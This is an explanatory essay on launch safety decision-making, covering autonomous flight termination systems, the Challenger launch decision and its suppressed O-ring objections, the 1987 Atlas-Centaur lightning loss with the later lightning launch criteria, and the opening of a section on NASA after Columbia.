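When a computer replaces the officer, engineers have to make the officer's judgements in advance. An officer who sees an odd tracking reading can wait a moment to see whether it is a fault in the data. For a computer, someone has to decide beforehand how long the rocket may fly without good data. The FAA requires a flight safety system to end a flight if valid data show that the rocket has broken a limit. The system must also end the flight if the rocket might go on to break a limit and either the data are invalid or the rocket is approaching a condition that could disable the system. Engineers have to define "might" and "approaching" as numbers before launch.

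As with the shuttle's launch software, persuasion cannot change the computer's decision, but the computer acts only on problems that engineers foresaw. In a fast failure, a human officer may not recognise an unforeseen problem in the few seconds available either, so losing human judgement probably matters less than it sounds. It matters more when a rocket is drifting slowly and someone could still work out what is wrong.

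The range keeps its power over such rockets, but uses it before launch. Its safety office still has to approve the flight plan and the termination system's design and testing, and it gives the final safety approval to launch. For safety-critical software on licensed launches, the FAA requires testing by a team independent of the developers, and no one may approve their own work. The outsider's most important chance to say no now comes during a review of code or a table of limits, when it is probably easier to miss a problem than when a rocket is heading for Florida.

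The Space Force wanted autonomous systems largely because they take less work. General Stephen Purdy, then commander of the Eastern Range, estimated that a launch needed about 16 range systems with a ground-commanded system and about 5 with an autonomous one, according to Air Force Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. Space Systems Command expected to free up 13 staff once every launch company had switched. Staff also had to reconfigure the ground equipment for each launch, which Purdy's deputy described as one of the main limits on the pace of launches. The equipment is also expensive to maintain because salt air corrodes it and animals chew through the wires.

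Purdy admitted that the Eastern Range had once been "the range of the 'No'", which was workable when it launched only four or five rockets a year. His remark shows that the range itself was under pressure to launch more often. Automating the destruct decision is one way to do that without loosening the limits on public risk, as long as the software is at least as good as the officers it replaces.

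The Space Force had planned to require autonomous systems for launches by 2025, but Artemis II still depended on a ground command in April 2026. With an autonomous system, NASA would not have had to repair a ground link that afternoon.

The United States had 199 licensed commercial launches in 2025, up from 9 in 2015, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, but it is hard to say how much of that growth comes from automation. The figures cover all launch sites, and reusable boosters and demand for satellites must account for much of the increase. Purdy's estimates are better evidence that autonomous systems removed a bottleneck than that they caused the growth.

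The growth in launches also means that the public's total risk can rise even if every launch meets the limit on expected casualties. That limit applies to each launch, and a reentry has its own limit at the same level, so neither caps the total for a year. Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* reports that the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal year 2025 and forecasts 507 a year by 2036. If every operation were right at the limit, the public could expect about one casualty in 49 years at the 2025 rate and about one in 20 years at the 2036 rate. Most launches are probably well below the limit, but if the average risk per operation stayed the same, the total would still more than double.

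## Challenger, 1986: an objection that never reached the poll

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand solid booster. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued that it was too cold for the rubber seals in the joints. For part of that evening, the company formally advised NASA not to launch.

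The launch director, Gene Thomas, never heard about the objection. Neither did Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, the NASA associate administrator in charge of spaceflight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the two days almost hour by hour, mostly from the testimony of witnesses who had reputations to protect and who contradict one another on a few points.

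An objection about the boosters had to pass through several people. Thiokol answered to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, where Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project. Mulloy reported to Stanley Reinartz, who managed all of Marshall's shuttle projects. Reinartz reported to Aldrich, and Aldrich to Moore.

### The afternoon of 27 January

NASA had planned to launch on the 27th, but the mission management team scrubbed at 12:36 p.m. because of crosswinds. Over the next half hour, the team polled everyone responsible on whether they could try again at 9:38 the next morning. Nobody reported a problem with the booster motors. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that his specialists had considered the fuel for the steering system and the boosters' recovery batteries, which had a written temperature limit, unlike the joints.

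The Utah engineers had not yet considered the forecast when the team took this poll. They did so because Lawrence Wear, the NASA manager who ran Marshall's office for the booster motors, asked a Thiokol manager at about 1 p.m. whether the cold worried the company, and that manager phoned Utah.

At 2 p.m. the management team met again, with Aldrich and Moore in charge. Forecasters now expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about 11 hours. The team discussed frozen drains and fire-suppression water, decided to turn on heaters in the orbiter, and let the countdown continue. It asked its members to review the situation and call if they found a problem. An engineer in Utah who found one would normally have had to report it through his managers.

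Half an hour later Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, called together Roger Boisjoly and several other engineers. Ebeling recalled that after an hour they were "very adamant" about the cold, because the forecast was far below any temperature in their flight data. At about 4 p.m. he phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center. McDonald got the latest forecast, 26°F at launch time, and told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, because he wanted the engineers, not the programme managers, to make the decision.

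NASA and Thiokol held a first teleconference at 5:45 p.m. Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, took this as a recommendation to delay, but Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. NASA and Thiokol agreed to talk again that evening, once Thiokol had sent its data. Lovingood advised Reinartz to bring in Marshall's director, William Lucas, and to warn Aldrich. At 6:30 Lovingood phoned Reinartz again to say that if Thiokol persisted, NASA should not launch.

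Reinartz and Mulloy visited Lucas in his motel room at about 7 p.m. and told him about the concern and the upcoming call. Reinartz did not recall passing on the advice that Lucas should take part, and he did not tell Aldrich. When a commissioner asked whether he had decided not to take the matter up a level, Reinartz said he had.

### Thiokol says no, then yes

More than 30 people joined the second call, which began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

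Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition, pressure bent the joints slightly open, and the rings had a fraction of a second to seal the gap. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow them by hardening the rubber. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the first ring sealed late, the second might already have lost contact with the metal.

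Boisjoly's main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, the coldest so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Engineers later found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints, a sign that hot gas had got past the first ring. Somebody on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage had been much worse in the cold. When others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

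Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy asked for the view of Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol manager whose job was to give him the company's formal recommendations. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

Mulloy argued that the data did not change the reasoning that had justified earlier shuttle flights. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled, although he testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to Thiokol's reading of the data. At some point that night, Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. He thought only the people with him at Kennedy had heard the remark about April.

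Hardy added that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. This in effect gave Thiokol a veto, as long as its managers were willing to keep saying no to their customer.

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk in private, and the caucus lasted about half an hour. McDonald told the commissioners that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint for the managers once more and stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the blackened grease. By his account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then made the decision.

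The managers did have technical arguments. In tests, an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it, which they took to be about three times the worst damage seen so far. They also argued that the second ring would seal if the first did not. But NASA had decided in December 1982 that it could not rely on the second ring, and had classed the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

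At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The engineers had just lost the argument in front of their own vice presidents, so Reinartz could learn very little from their silence.

McDonald, who was at Kennedy and had not joined the caucus, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the call. He gave three reasons to cancel: the O-rings, ice on the pad, and rough seas that had forced the booster recovery ships to head for shore. The two managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

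They phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 and talked about the ships and the ice, but not the O-rings. Aldrich heard that NASA might lose some parachutes and decided to proceed. The launch commit criteria included the weather in the recovery area, so Mulloy had to discuss it with Aldrich, but they did not include the temperature of the joints. Mulloy testified that the O-ring question belonged at his own level, had been resolved there, and required no waiver.

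### Ice on the pad

Lucas asked about the matter at 5 a.m. on the 28th. Reinartz and Mulloy told him that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had agreed there was no problem. Lucas was not in the chain that approved the launch, and he did not mention the concern to Aldrich or Moore. He later said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. He also admitted knowing that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F.

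Meanwhile ice had covered much of the launch tower. To keep the pipes from bursting, workers had left water running slowly through them all night, which NASA had never done before. Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, feared that the ice would fly up at ignition and damage the orbiter's heat-shield tiles. From California, the head of its shuttle division, Rocco Petrone, told his managers at Kennedy to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch.

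The message was weaker by the time it reached the management team at 9 a.m. Robert Glaysher, one of those managers, testified that he had said "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered that Glaysher would not give an unqualified "go", because the ice posed a small risk that nobody could quantify, but did not ask him to stop. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and three senior NASA managers recommended launching. One of them said that Rockwell's warning had not sounded like its usual "no-go". Rockwell's vice president for engineering agreed that he had never said "no-go".

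The commissioners found Rockwell's position ambiguous and the decision to launch questionable, although the ice did not cause the accident. One of them, General Donald Kutyna, said that in a launch conference "maybe" isn't an answer. But Aldrich had polled Glaysher and accepted an answer that was neither "go" nor "no-go". A poll can force a doubtful contractor to commit only if the person running it insists on a "go" or a "no-go".

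That morning the ice team also measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster, the one that failed. The team did not report these readings, because the launch commit criteria set no limit on surface temperature.

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 and broke up 73 seconds later. At 110 seconds, the range safety officer destroyed the boosters, which removed the danger to people below but could not help the crew.

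### The constraint and its six waivers

Six months before the accident, Mulloy and a Marshall committee placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle because of the O-rings. Under Marshall's rules, this blocked launches until engineers fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. In June 1985, engineers had taken apart a booster from an April flight and found that the first ring in its nozzle joint had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, when Thiokol had predicted 0.070 at most, and had damaged the second ring too.

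Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint required him to show at each readiness review that the latest damage was still within past experience. Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself and could also lift it. It could therefore stop a launch only if he changed his mind, although it looked like a written limit that would work without anyone objecting.

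The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger failed at a joint between two segments. That July, Boisjoly had warned Lund in a memo that the same sequence of events in a segment joint could kill a crew. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later told Mulloy that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle, it was suspect for the segments too.

NASA's rules required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about launch constraints, but Aldrich, Moore and Thomas did not know about the constraint or its waivers. Moore had heard about the damaged rings, though, at a readiness review in July 1985, and in August Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history. The commissioners thought this briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but the briefing concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

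For Challenger there was not even a record of a waiver. In December Thiokol had asked Marshall to close its reports on the O-ring problem, although the company was still working on a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the internal request, testified that he had done so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January. Mulloy called that entry a mistake and said it was why the constraint did not come up at the readiness review. But the main review took place on 15 January, eight days before that entry. An entry from December had already noted Thiokol's request and may be what misled the reviewers.

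### What the temperature evidence showed

On the night of the 27th the managers compared the flights that had suffered O-ring damage. These had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The managers left out the flights without damage, which would have shown how often the O-rings came back intact from warm launches.

When the commissioners added those flights, it was plain that damage was more common in the cold. They found damage to segment joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The better figure is three of 19, because one flight's boosters were lost at sea and nobody could inspect them. If the seven damaged flights had been scattered at random among the 23 inspected, regardless of temperature, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 250.

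Leak testing was another possible cause. From February 1984, technicians tested the segment joints at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. All four cold flights came after this change, so the right-hand column below counts only flights after it.

| O-ring temperature | All flights with recovered boosters | Flights after the leak test changed |
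|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 of 4 damaged | 4 of 4 damaged |
| 66°F or above | 3 of 19 damaged | 2 of 11 damaged |

Even among those 15 flights, the four coldest would all have had damage by chance only about 1 time in 90. The sample is still small, though, and the commissioners drew the line between cold and warm after the accident. The earlier flights also showed only damage, since no segment joint had ever leaked badly enough to destroy a shuttle. Challenger's O-rings were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the flight record could not show how likely they were to fail. A better chart would have made the engineers' case much stronger, but it would not have proved it.

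In 1985 Thiokol had also run laboratory tests of whether an O-ring could keep up with metal surfaces moving apart, roughly as they do when a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. That was strong evidence that cold mattered. But a joint has well under a second to seal, so the test also implied trouble at 75°F, a temperature at which shuttles had flown safely. The results were better evidence that the backup ring was weak in any weather than they were a basis for setting a temperature limit.

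Mulloy had evidence against the objection. In two tests at 30°F an O-ring had sealed under gas pressure, though in a test device rather than a real joint. Thiokol had also fired full-size motors on the ground at temperatures as low as 40°F with no damage to the segment joints. But those motors lay on their sides, and workers had tried to repair the putty before firing them.

Thiokol's limit of 53°F was easy to challenge because it was only the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and nobody could show that anything changed at that temperature. McDonald said he could see why NASA disputed it, but not why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified. Mulloy answered that the 40°F figure applied to the bulk of the propellant, which was much warmer than the air. McDonald thought this reading absurd. An objection based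 on 40°F would probably have been harder to dismiss.

### Proving that it would fail

In an ordinary readiness review the contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly, but on the night of the 27th Thiokol's engineers had to show that it was not. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", Lund testified, and the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He said he noticed the reversal only days later.

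The physicist Richard Feynman, a commissioner, pointed out that proof of this kind was impossible. Challenger had six joints between booster segments, and five of them held in that cold, so an engineer who had "proved" that all the joints would fail would have been wrong.

Nobody had flight data for an O-ring at 31°F. Missing data is normally a reason to wait, and the range applied that rule to its destruct link before Artemis II. Instead, the gap was used that night to call the engineers' case "inconclusive" and to justify launching. Rockwell also could not prove that it was safe to launch with the ice. NASA normally required such proof, but the launch went ahead.

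The other part of the failure was that the people who decided to launch did not know of Thiokol's objections. William Rogers, who chaired the inquiry, asked Aldrich, Moore, Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center whether they had known, and all four said no. Thomas added that, had he known, he would not have launched below 53°F. He said this after seven people had died, so his certainty should be discounted somewhat. But he and his colleagues never got to consider the objections, because the managers who knew of them thought the matter was settled. No one from NASA's safety staff was on the management team that morning either. NASA had no effective way for an objection to reach senior officials if a manager did not pass it on, and it tried to fix this with the rules on dissent it wrote after the loss of Columbia in 2003.

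### Two explanations

The commissioners blamed flawed communication and management. They found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems internal instead of reporting them. They also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the commission's verdict as being that a predictable accident was not prevented.

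Schedule pressure is a large part of this account. The shuttle flew nine missions in 1985, and NASA planned 15 for 1986 and 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission concluded that the programme was already short of staff, spare parts and training time. Its recommendation on flight rate, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, describes "a relentless pressure" to fly more often. Thiokol also worried that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor, as Boisjoly had warned in July 1985.

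There is less evidence that the schedule drove the decision that night. NASA had scrubbed the launch for wind only hours earlier, and Hardy had said he would not go against Thiokol. Mason claimed that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, though he had an obvious reason to say so. Boisjoly felt strong pressure, but he described it as pressure to prove his case and did not mention a deadline.

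The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, the "normalization of deviance", in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). A group sees something its design does not allow, finds a reason to accept it, and no accident follows. The accepted deviation then becomes the standard for judging the next one, until people inside the group no longer see a deviation.

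The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. After the first erosion in 1981, engineers calculated how much of a ring could erode before it failed to seal. In 1984 they put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and tests showed that a ring could survive 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent. In early 1985 Thiokol called the damage "not desirable" but "acceptable". Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

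Vaughan, though, argued that managers mostly followed the rules and sincerely thought the risk acceptable, rather than knowingly gambling with lives to keep to a schedule. She thought the engineers lost the argument partly because their evidence fell short of the numerical standard that both sides had used for years. Schedule pressure still mattered in her account, but it worked by slowly shaping what everyone regarded as a normal amount of risk, so it could affect the decision even if managers did not feel rushed that night.

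But not everyone at NASA and Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal. Engineers at Marshall had called the joint design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. In October 1985 Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!", and he thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. Lund's testimony also counts against Vaughan's account, since he said Marshall had departed from its usual practice that evening.

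The commissioners' explanation doesn't fit the headquarters briefing of August 1985 well, because communication worked and the shuttle kept flying. It is better at explaining the night before the launch, when Reinartz chose not to tell Aldrich and nobody else did. Vaughan better explains why NASA was still using that joint after 24 flights. If she is right, waiting for a warm afternoon would probably have saved Challenger's crew, but NASA would have had one more successful flight to cite the next time an engineer objected to launching in the cold.

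## Atlas-Centaur 67, 1987: a launch allowed by the written rules

Fourteen months after Challenger, NASA lost another rocket to the weather at Cape Canaveral. Air Force forecasters had told the launch director that conditions were acceptable, and at 4:22 p.m. on 26 March 1987 an uncrewed Atlas-Centaur carrying a Navy communications satellite lifted off into heavy rain and thick cloud. About 48 seconds later it triggered a lightning flash, which followed its exhaust trail to the ground.

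*The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* (Christian, Mazur and colleagues, 1989) reports that the lightning sent a stray signal into the flight computer's wiring. The computer then ordered the engines to swing to one side, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart. At about 70 seconds the range safety officer ordered the rocket destroyed. The rocket apparently never received the command and was already breaking up by then, according to The Space Review's *Weather and launch failures*, so it could have been saved only before liftoff.

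### How a rocket triggers lightning

A rocket can trigger lightning in conditions that would not produce it naturally, because the rocket and its long, hot exhaust trail conduct electricity and concentrate the electric field around them. Roeder and McNamara put the increase in field strength at more than a hundredfold, so a rocket can trigger a flash in a field 100 times weaker than natural lightning needs.

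NASA had known that rockets could trigger lightning since November 1969, when Apollo 12 did so twice in its first minute. The strikes disconnected three fuel cells and knocked out the spacecraft's attitude reference, but the mission went on safely. According to *Moonport*, the investigators opposed modifying the spacecraft and recommended stricter launch rules instead. From Apollo 13 onwards, NASA would not launch if the flight path passed within 8 kilometres of a thunderstorm or through cumulus clouds with tops at 3,050 metres or higher. Protection against lightning therefore depended on the rules and the people who applied them.

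In 1976 another Atlas had about 30 seconds of poor telemetry, possibly because it triggered a lightning strike. Apparently nobody looked into that possibility closely, and the rules stayed the same.

### Did the rules allow the launch?

Jon Busse, who headed NASA's investigation board, told reporters four days after the accident that, as far as he knew, the team had not broken any launch restrictions, including one against launching with lightning within five miles of the pad. Instruments had recorded a strike 17.8 miles away 16 minutes before launch, but none within five miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*.

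Sensors near the pad also measured the electric field at ground level. One read minus 8,207 volts per metre two minutes before liftoff and minus 7,360 at liftoff. A reading of minus 1,000 was enough to delay a space shuttle, but NASA spokesman Hugh Harris told UPI that the five-mile rule was the only electrical constraint on an Atlas-Centaur. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket May Have Sustained 9 Lightning Strikes* that NASA used the field readings only for shuttle launches.

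The five-mile rule treated nearby lightning as the sign of danger. That works poorly for triggered lightning, because a cloud can hold enough charge to endanger a rocket without having produced a flash. The field sensors measured the danger more directly, but no Atlas-Centaur rule required anyone to act on their readings.

Whether the written rules allowed the launch is disputed. The Space Review argues that the launch team ignored adequate rules, and it lists several other rules, including a ban on flying through cloud more than 5,000 feet thick if any part of it was at freezing temperature. But it gives the lightning limit as three miles, not five, so its list may not match the rules NASA was using.

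Busse had spoken before his full board first met. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*, the board later found "no convincing evidence" that the launch team had met an important criterion, avoiding potential electrical hazards. The board did not quite find that the team broke a rule, but if the team needed evidence that it was avoiding electrical hazards, it should not have launched. The launch probably satisfied the five-mile rule but not the broader requirement, which set no numerical limit.

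### Who knew about the readings

Air Force meteorologists recorded the electric field readings before liftoff, UPI reported, and Air Force forecasters told the launch director, James Womack, that conditions were acceptable. It is unclear whether anyone gave Womack the numbers. The press reports and The Space Review mention no objections to the launch. No engineer seems to have tried to stop it, as engineers did before Challenger.

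Martin Uman, a lightning expert at the University of Florida, blamed the forecasters' training. He told UPI that the Air Force replaced them every couple of years and gave them no courses in atmospheric electricity. That would help explain why they didn't mention the field readings, since a forecaster who knew the five-mile rule but not how rockets trigger lightning would have had little reason to.

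The weather was also hard to observe. A reconnaissance aircraft could not take off because of bad weather at its base, and lightning drove away the helicopters that were supposed to judge its distance. This makes the claim that there was no lightning within five miles somewhat less reliable. Reports from passing aircraft conflicted. According to The Space Review, launch teams had got into the habit of collecting data until they had an answer they liked.

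The meteorologist finally said, "Okay, I'm go if you are." The Space Review interprets this as "I don't know". He had no "go" vote; his job was only to say whether the weather met the limits. His answer left the decision to the managers, who could take it as his approval. *Challenger*'s managers had accepted a similarly vague answer from Rockwell about the ice.

The people who needed to discuss the weather were in different buildings. Air Force leaders were in the range control centre, NASA's rocket and satellite staff were in the blockhouse and the telemetry centre, and the forecasters were in the weather station. It was also unclear who was in charge. The Air Force had bought the satellite for the Navy, NASA had bought the rocket for the Air Force, and the manufacturer, General Dynamics, claimed the launch was commercial and under its control.

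A launch attempt at Vandenberg in November 1985 had gone differently. A weather balloon released three hours before the planned liftoff showed acceptable winds, so the rules did not require another. But the meteorologist, who was in the control room, told the Air Force test director that the winds were about to change and recommended releasing an optional last balloon. The test director agreed, over protests that they already had enough data. Fifteen minutes before liftoff was due, the results showed winds 18 percent beyond what the rocket could withstand. The Air Force launched it successfully a couple of weeks later and gave the meteorologist a medal. This account comes only from The Space Review, but the episode suggests that it helps to have the weather officer in the same room as the decision-maker.

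### Why everyone can say "go"

In a go/no-go poll, each person answers for the limits assigned to their position. If the weather limit is lightning within five miles and nobody has seen any, the correct answer is "go". Electric field readings were part of the shuttle's launch rules, so nobody on the Atlas-Centaur team had to answer for them. Everyone could truthfully say "go" while a sensor near the pad measured a field eight times as strong as the one that would have stopped a shuttle launch.

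A poll can therefore catch a launch that violates a limit, but it can reveal a missing limit only if someone volunteers information that nobody requested. Challenger's launch criteria likewise had no limit on the temperature of the booster joints.

The missing limit in 1987 would have been easy to find, because NASA already applied it to another rocket at the same site. There is no sign that anyone considered a field of 8,000 volts per metre and decided it was acceptable for an uncrewed rocket, though NASA may have been willing to accept more weather risk without a crew.

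### New criteria and an independent panel

The accident board recommended that NASA clarify the duties of launch team members such as weather officers and launch directors. Several working groups then proposed new lightning rules, some of which conflicted. To resolve the conflicts, NASA headquarters and the Air Force's weather squadron at the Cape set up a committee of outside scientists, now called the Lightning Advisory Panel. A major revision of the rules followed in 1988.

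The panel's members come from universities, government laboratories and companies. One of them, Hugh Christian, was the lead author of the 1989 paper on the Atlas-Centaur strike. The panel recommends the precise wording of the rules but cannot impose them. Its recommendations need approval from NASA, the ranges and the launch contractors, according to *Avoiding Triggered Lightning Threat to Space Launch* by Roeder, Sardonia and colleagues. The contractors therefore have a say in the rules that can stop their launches, but only well before launch day.

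The 2006 rules had 12 lightning launch commit criteria. The table shows how four of them apply to the weather on 26 March 1987.

| Do not launch if | On 26 March 1987 | Would it have stopped the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning has occurred within 10 nautical miles of the flight path in the last 30 minutes | A strike 17.8 miles from the pad | No, judging by that strike |
| The field at the ground within 5 nautical miles has exceeded 1,500 volts per metre in the last 15 minutes | More than 8,000 | Yes |
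| The rocket would fly through a cloud layer more than 4,500 feet thick, partly between 0°C and −20°C | Thick cloud, exact depth uncertain | Probably |
| The rocket would fly through disturbed weather, with clouds that reach freezing level and moderate or heavier rain | Heavy rain | Probably |

Doubling the distance in the old rule would not have been enough, because the strike was farther away than that. The field limit alone would have prevented the accident.

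*Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2016) explains that crewed and uncrewed launches from federal ranges now follow the same rules. A launch team can no longer disregard a dangerous reading on the grounds that the limit applies to another rocket.

The standard of proof also changed. The launch weather team of up to eight members must agree unanimously, on clear and convincing evidence, that the launch violates none of the criteria. If any member has any doubt about a criterion, the team treats it as violated. The U.S. Space Force requires its weather officers to be "clear and convinced" before they give a "go", so "I'm go if you are" would count as a "no-go".

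As an exception, the countdown may continue without a field sensor if the team confirms that the sensor has failed. The other lightning criteria still apply, but this exception is less strict than the range's treatment of its destruct link before Artemis II.

### The good sense rule

One of the criteria, the "good sense" rule, applies when the weather team sees a hazard that no written limit covers. The team must report the hazard to the launch decision authority, the official who decides whether to launch. That official may then call a hold because of unstable weather.

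As Roeder and McNamara give the rule, a weather officer can raise a concern about a launch that meets every written limit, but someone else decides whether to proceed. Such a concern has much less force than a violated written criterion, though the rule is sometimes taken to mean that the officer can refuse the launch.

If the good sense rule had existed in 1987, a forecaster worried about the field readings would have had to tell Womack, who would then have had explicit grounds to hold, though he could still have launched. The rule only helps if the forecaster recognises the danger, so training matters as much as the wording. Launch weather officers must now pass formal training and tests before taking the job.

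Weather officers do stop launches late in the countdown. In October 2017, one halted an Atlas 5 with 97 seconds left, and bad weather postponed the launch for the second day in a row (Spaceflight Now, *Video weather causes Atlas 5 countdown hold*, 2017).

### The price of caution

Up to the mid-1990s, the lightning criteria scrubbed nearly 5 percent of launches from the Cape and delayed 35 percent. A scrub cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million, depending on the rocket, and added the strain of another attempt.

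These costs are small next to the loss of a rocket. If 5 percent of about 30 launches a year are scrubbed, at $1 million each, the cost is roughly $1.5 million a year. The rocket lost in 1987 cost $78 million and its satellite $83 million, enough to pay for about a century of scrubs. *Meteorological Support to Assure Safe Access to Space* (1998) puts the total cost of the accident to taxpayers at $250 million. The comparison is crude because it ignores inflation and the cost of delays, which are much more common than scrubs, but the criteria would be worth having even if they prevented only one such accident in several decades.

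They probably do better than that. *The 2009 Update To The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (McNamara, Roeder and Merceret) reports that no launch under the modern criteria had triggered lightning by early 2010. From Apollo 12 to the 1987 accident, about 17 years, there were two confirmed strikes and one suspected strike. At that rate, there would have been three or four more by 2010. The earlier rate is somewhat inflated because the period starts and ends with a strike, and better sensors may explain part of the improvement, but the clean record is still decent evidence that the criteria work.

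*Meteorological Support for Space Operations* (1988), a National Research Council panel's review of NASA's weather support, also suggested that the lightning threat might already have led NASA managers into "overconservatism", so that almost any cloud overhead could delay a launch. In its chapter "Sensitivity of the Space Program to Weather Elements", the panel feared that the launch director would have no choice but to issue waivers if the new rules left too few chances to launch. NASA had already issued an average of two waivers of launch criteria per shuttle flight.

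The panel wanted NASA to measure how much risk each kind of weather posed and base the limits on that. This made sense, because people who see a rule stop many safe launches learn that it is usually wrong, and they will be readier to waive it on the day when it is right. At the time there were only crude data on how strong a cloud's electric field had to be for a rocket to trigger lightning.

Scientists spent the next two decades collecting better data, largely by flying aircraft with field sensors through and around clouds. After flights in 1990–92, NASA and the Air Force allowed rockets to fly through some taller cumulus clouds. In early summer 1996, raised field readings just after sunrise, with no significant clouds around, threatened to scrub a shuttle launch. The launch team waited, and the readings dropped in time for the shuttle to launch on schedule. The rules made an exception for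 this "sunrise effect" only after balloon measurements, which NASA paid for later that summer, confirmed that it was too shallow to trigger lightning.

Some of the evidence supported stricter rules. Flights in 2000 and 2001 detected dangerous electric fields in parts of clouds that gave only a faint radar echo, beyond what the rules treated as the cloud's edge. In 2003 the Air Force and NASA tightened their definition of the edge. In 2005 and again in October 2009, they relaxed the rules on anvil clouds, the flat tops that spread out from thunderstorms. A month later, an Atlas launched on a day when the old rules would have forced a scrub costing $1.4 million.

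The thick-cloud rule has been harder to improve. McNamara and colleagues reported that it always warned of danger when there was any, but that its false alarm rate was "much higher than 80%", so it often stopped launches that would probably have been safe. The scientists had meant to study thick clouds during the 2000–01 flights, but a drought left too few to measure, and the rule therefore stayed the same in 2009. It is also one of the rules that would probably have kept Atlas-Centaur 67 on the ground.

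## NASA after Columbia: recorded dissent in 2006 and 2024

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way back from orbit, killing its crew of seven. Foam insulation had come off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after liftoff and broken a hole in the front edge of the left wing that let in hot gas during reentry. Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after launch. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not think foam could do serious harm and called off the request.

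Like Thiokol's engineers before Challenger, the engineers worried about Columbia could not prove the danger, and the managers they told did not pass the concern on. This time the investigators wanted to change who had the authority to say no to a launch.

### A programme that granted its own waivers

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that if investigators identified only the broken part and the person who made the mistake, NASA would replace both and wrongly believe it had solved the problem. The board traced the accident to the shuttle programme's history, including years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and a habit of treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

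The managers responsible for the shuttle's launch dates also decided whether it could fly outside its technical requirements. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster during another flight. Managers could have classed this as an in-flight anomaly, which would normally have required them to resolve it before flying again. They put it in a lesser category, and the shuttle flew twice more without a fix, the second time with Columbia. At the time, the programme was trying to deliver a section of the space station by February 2004.

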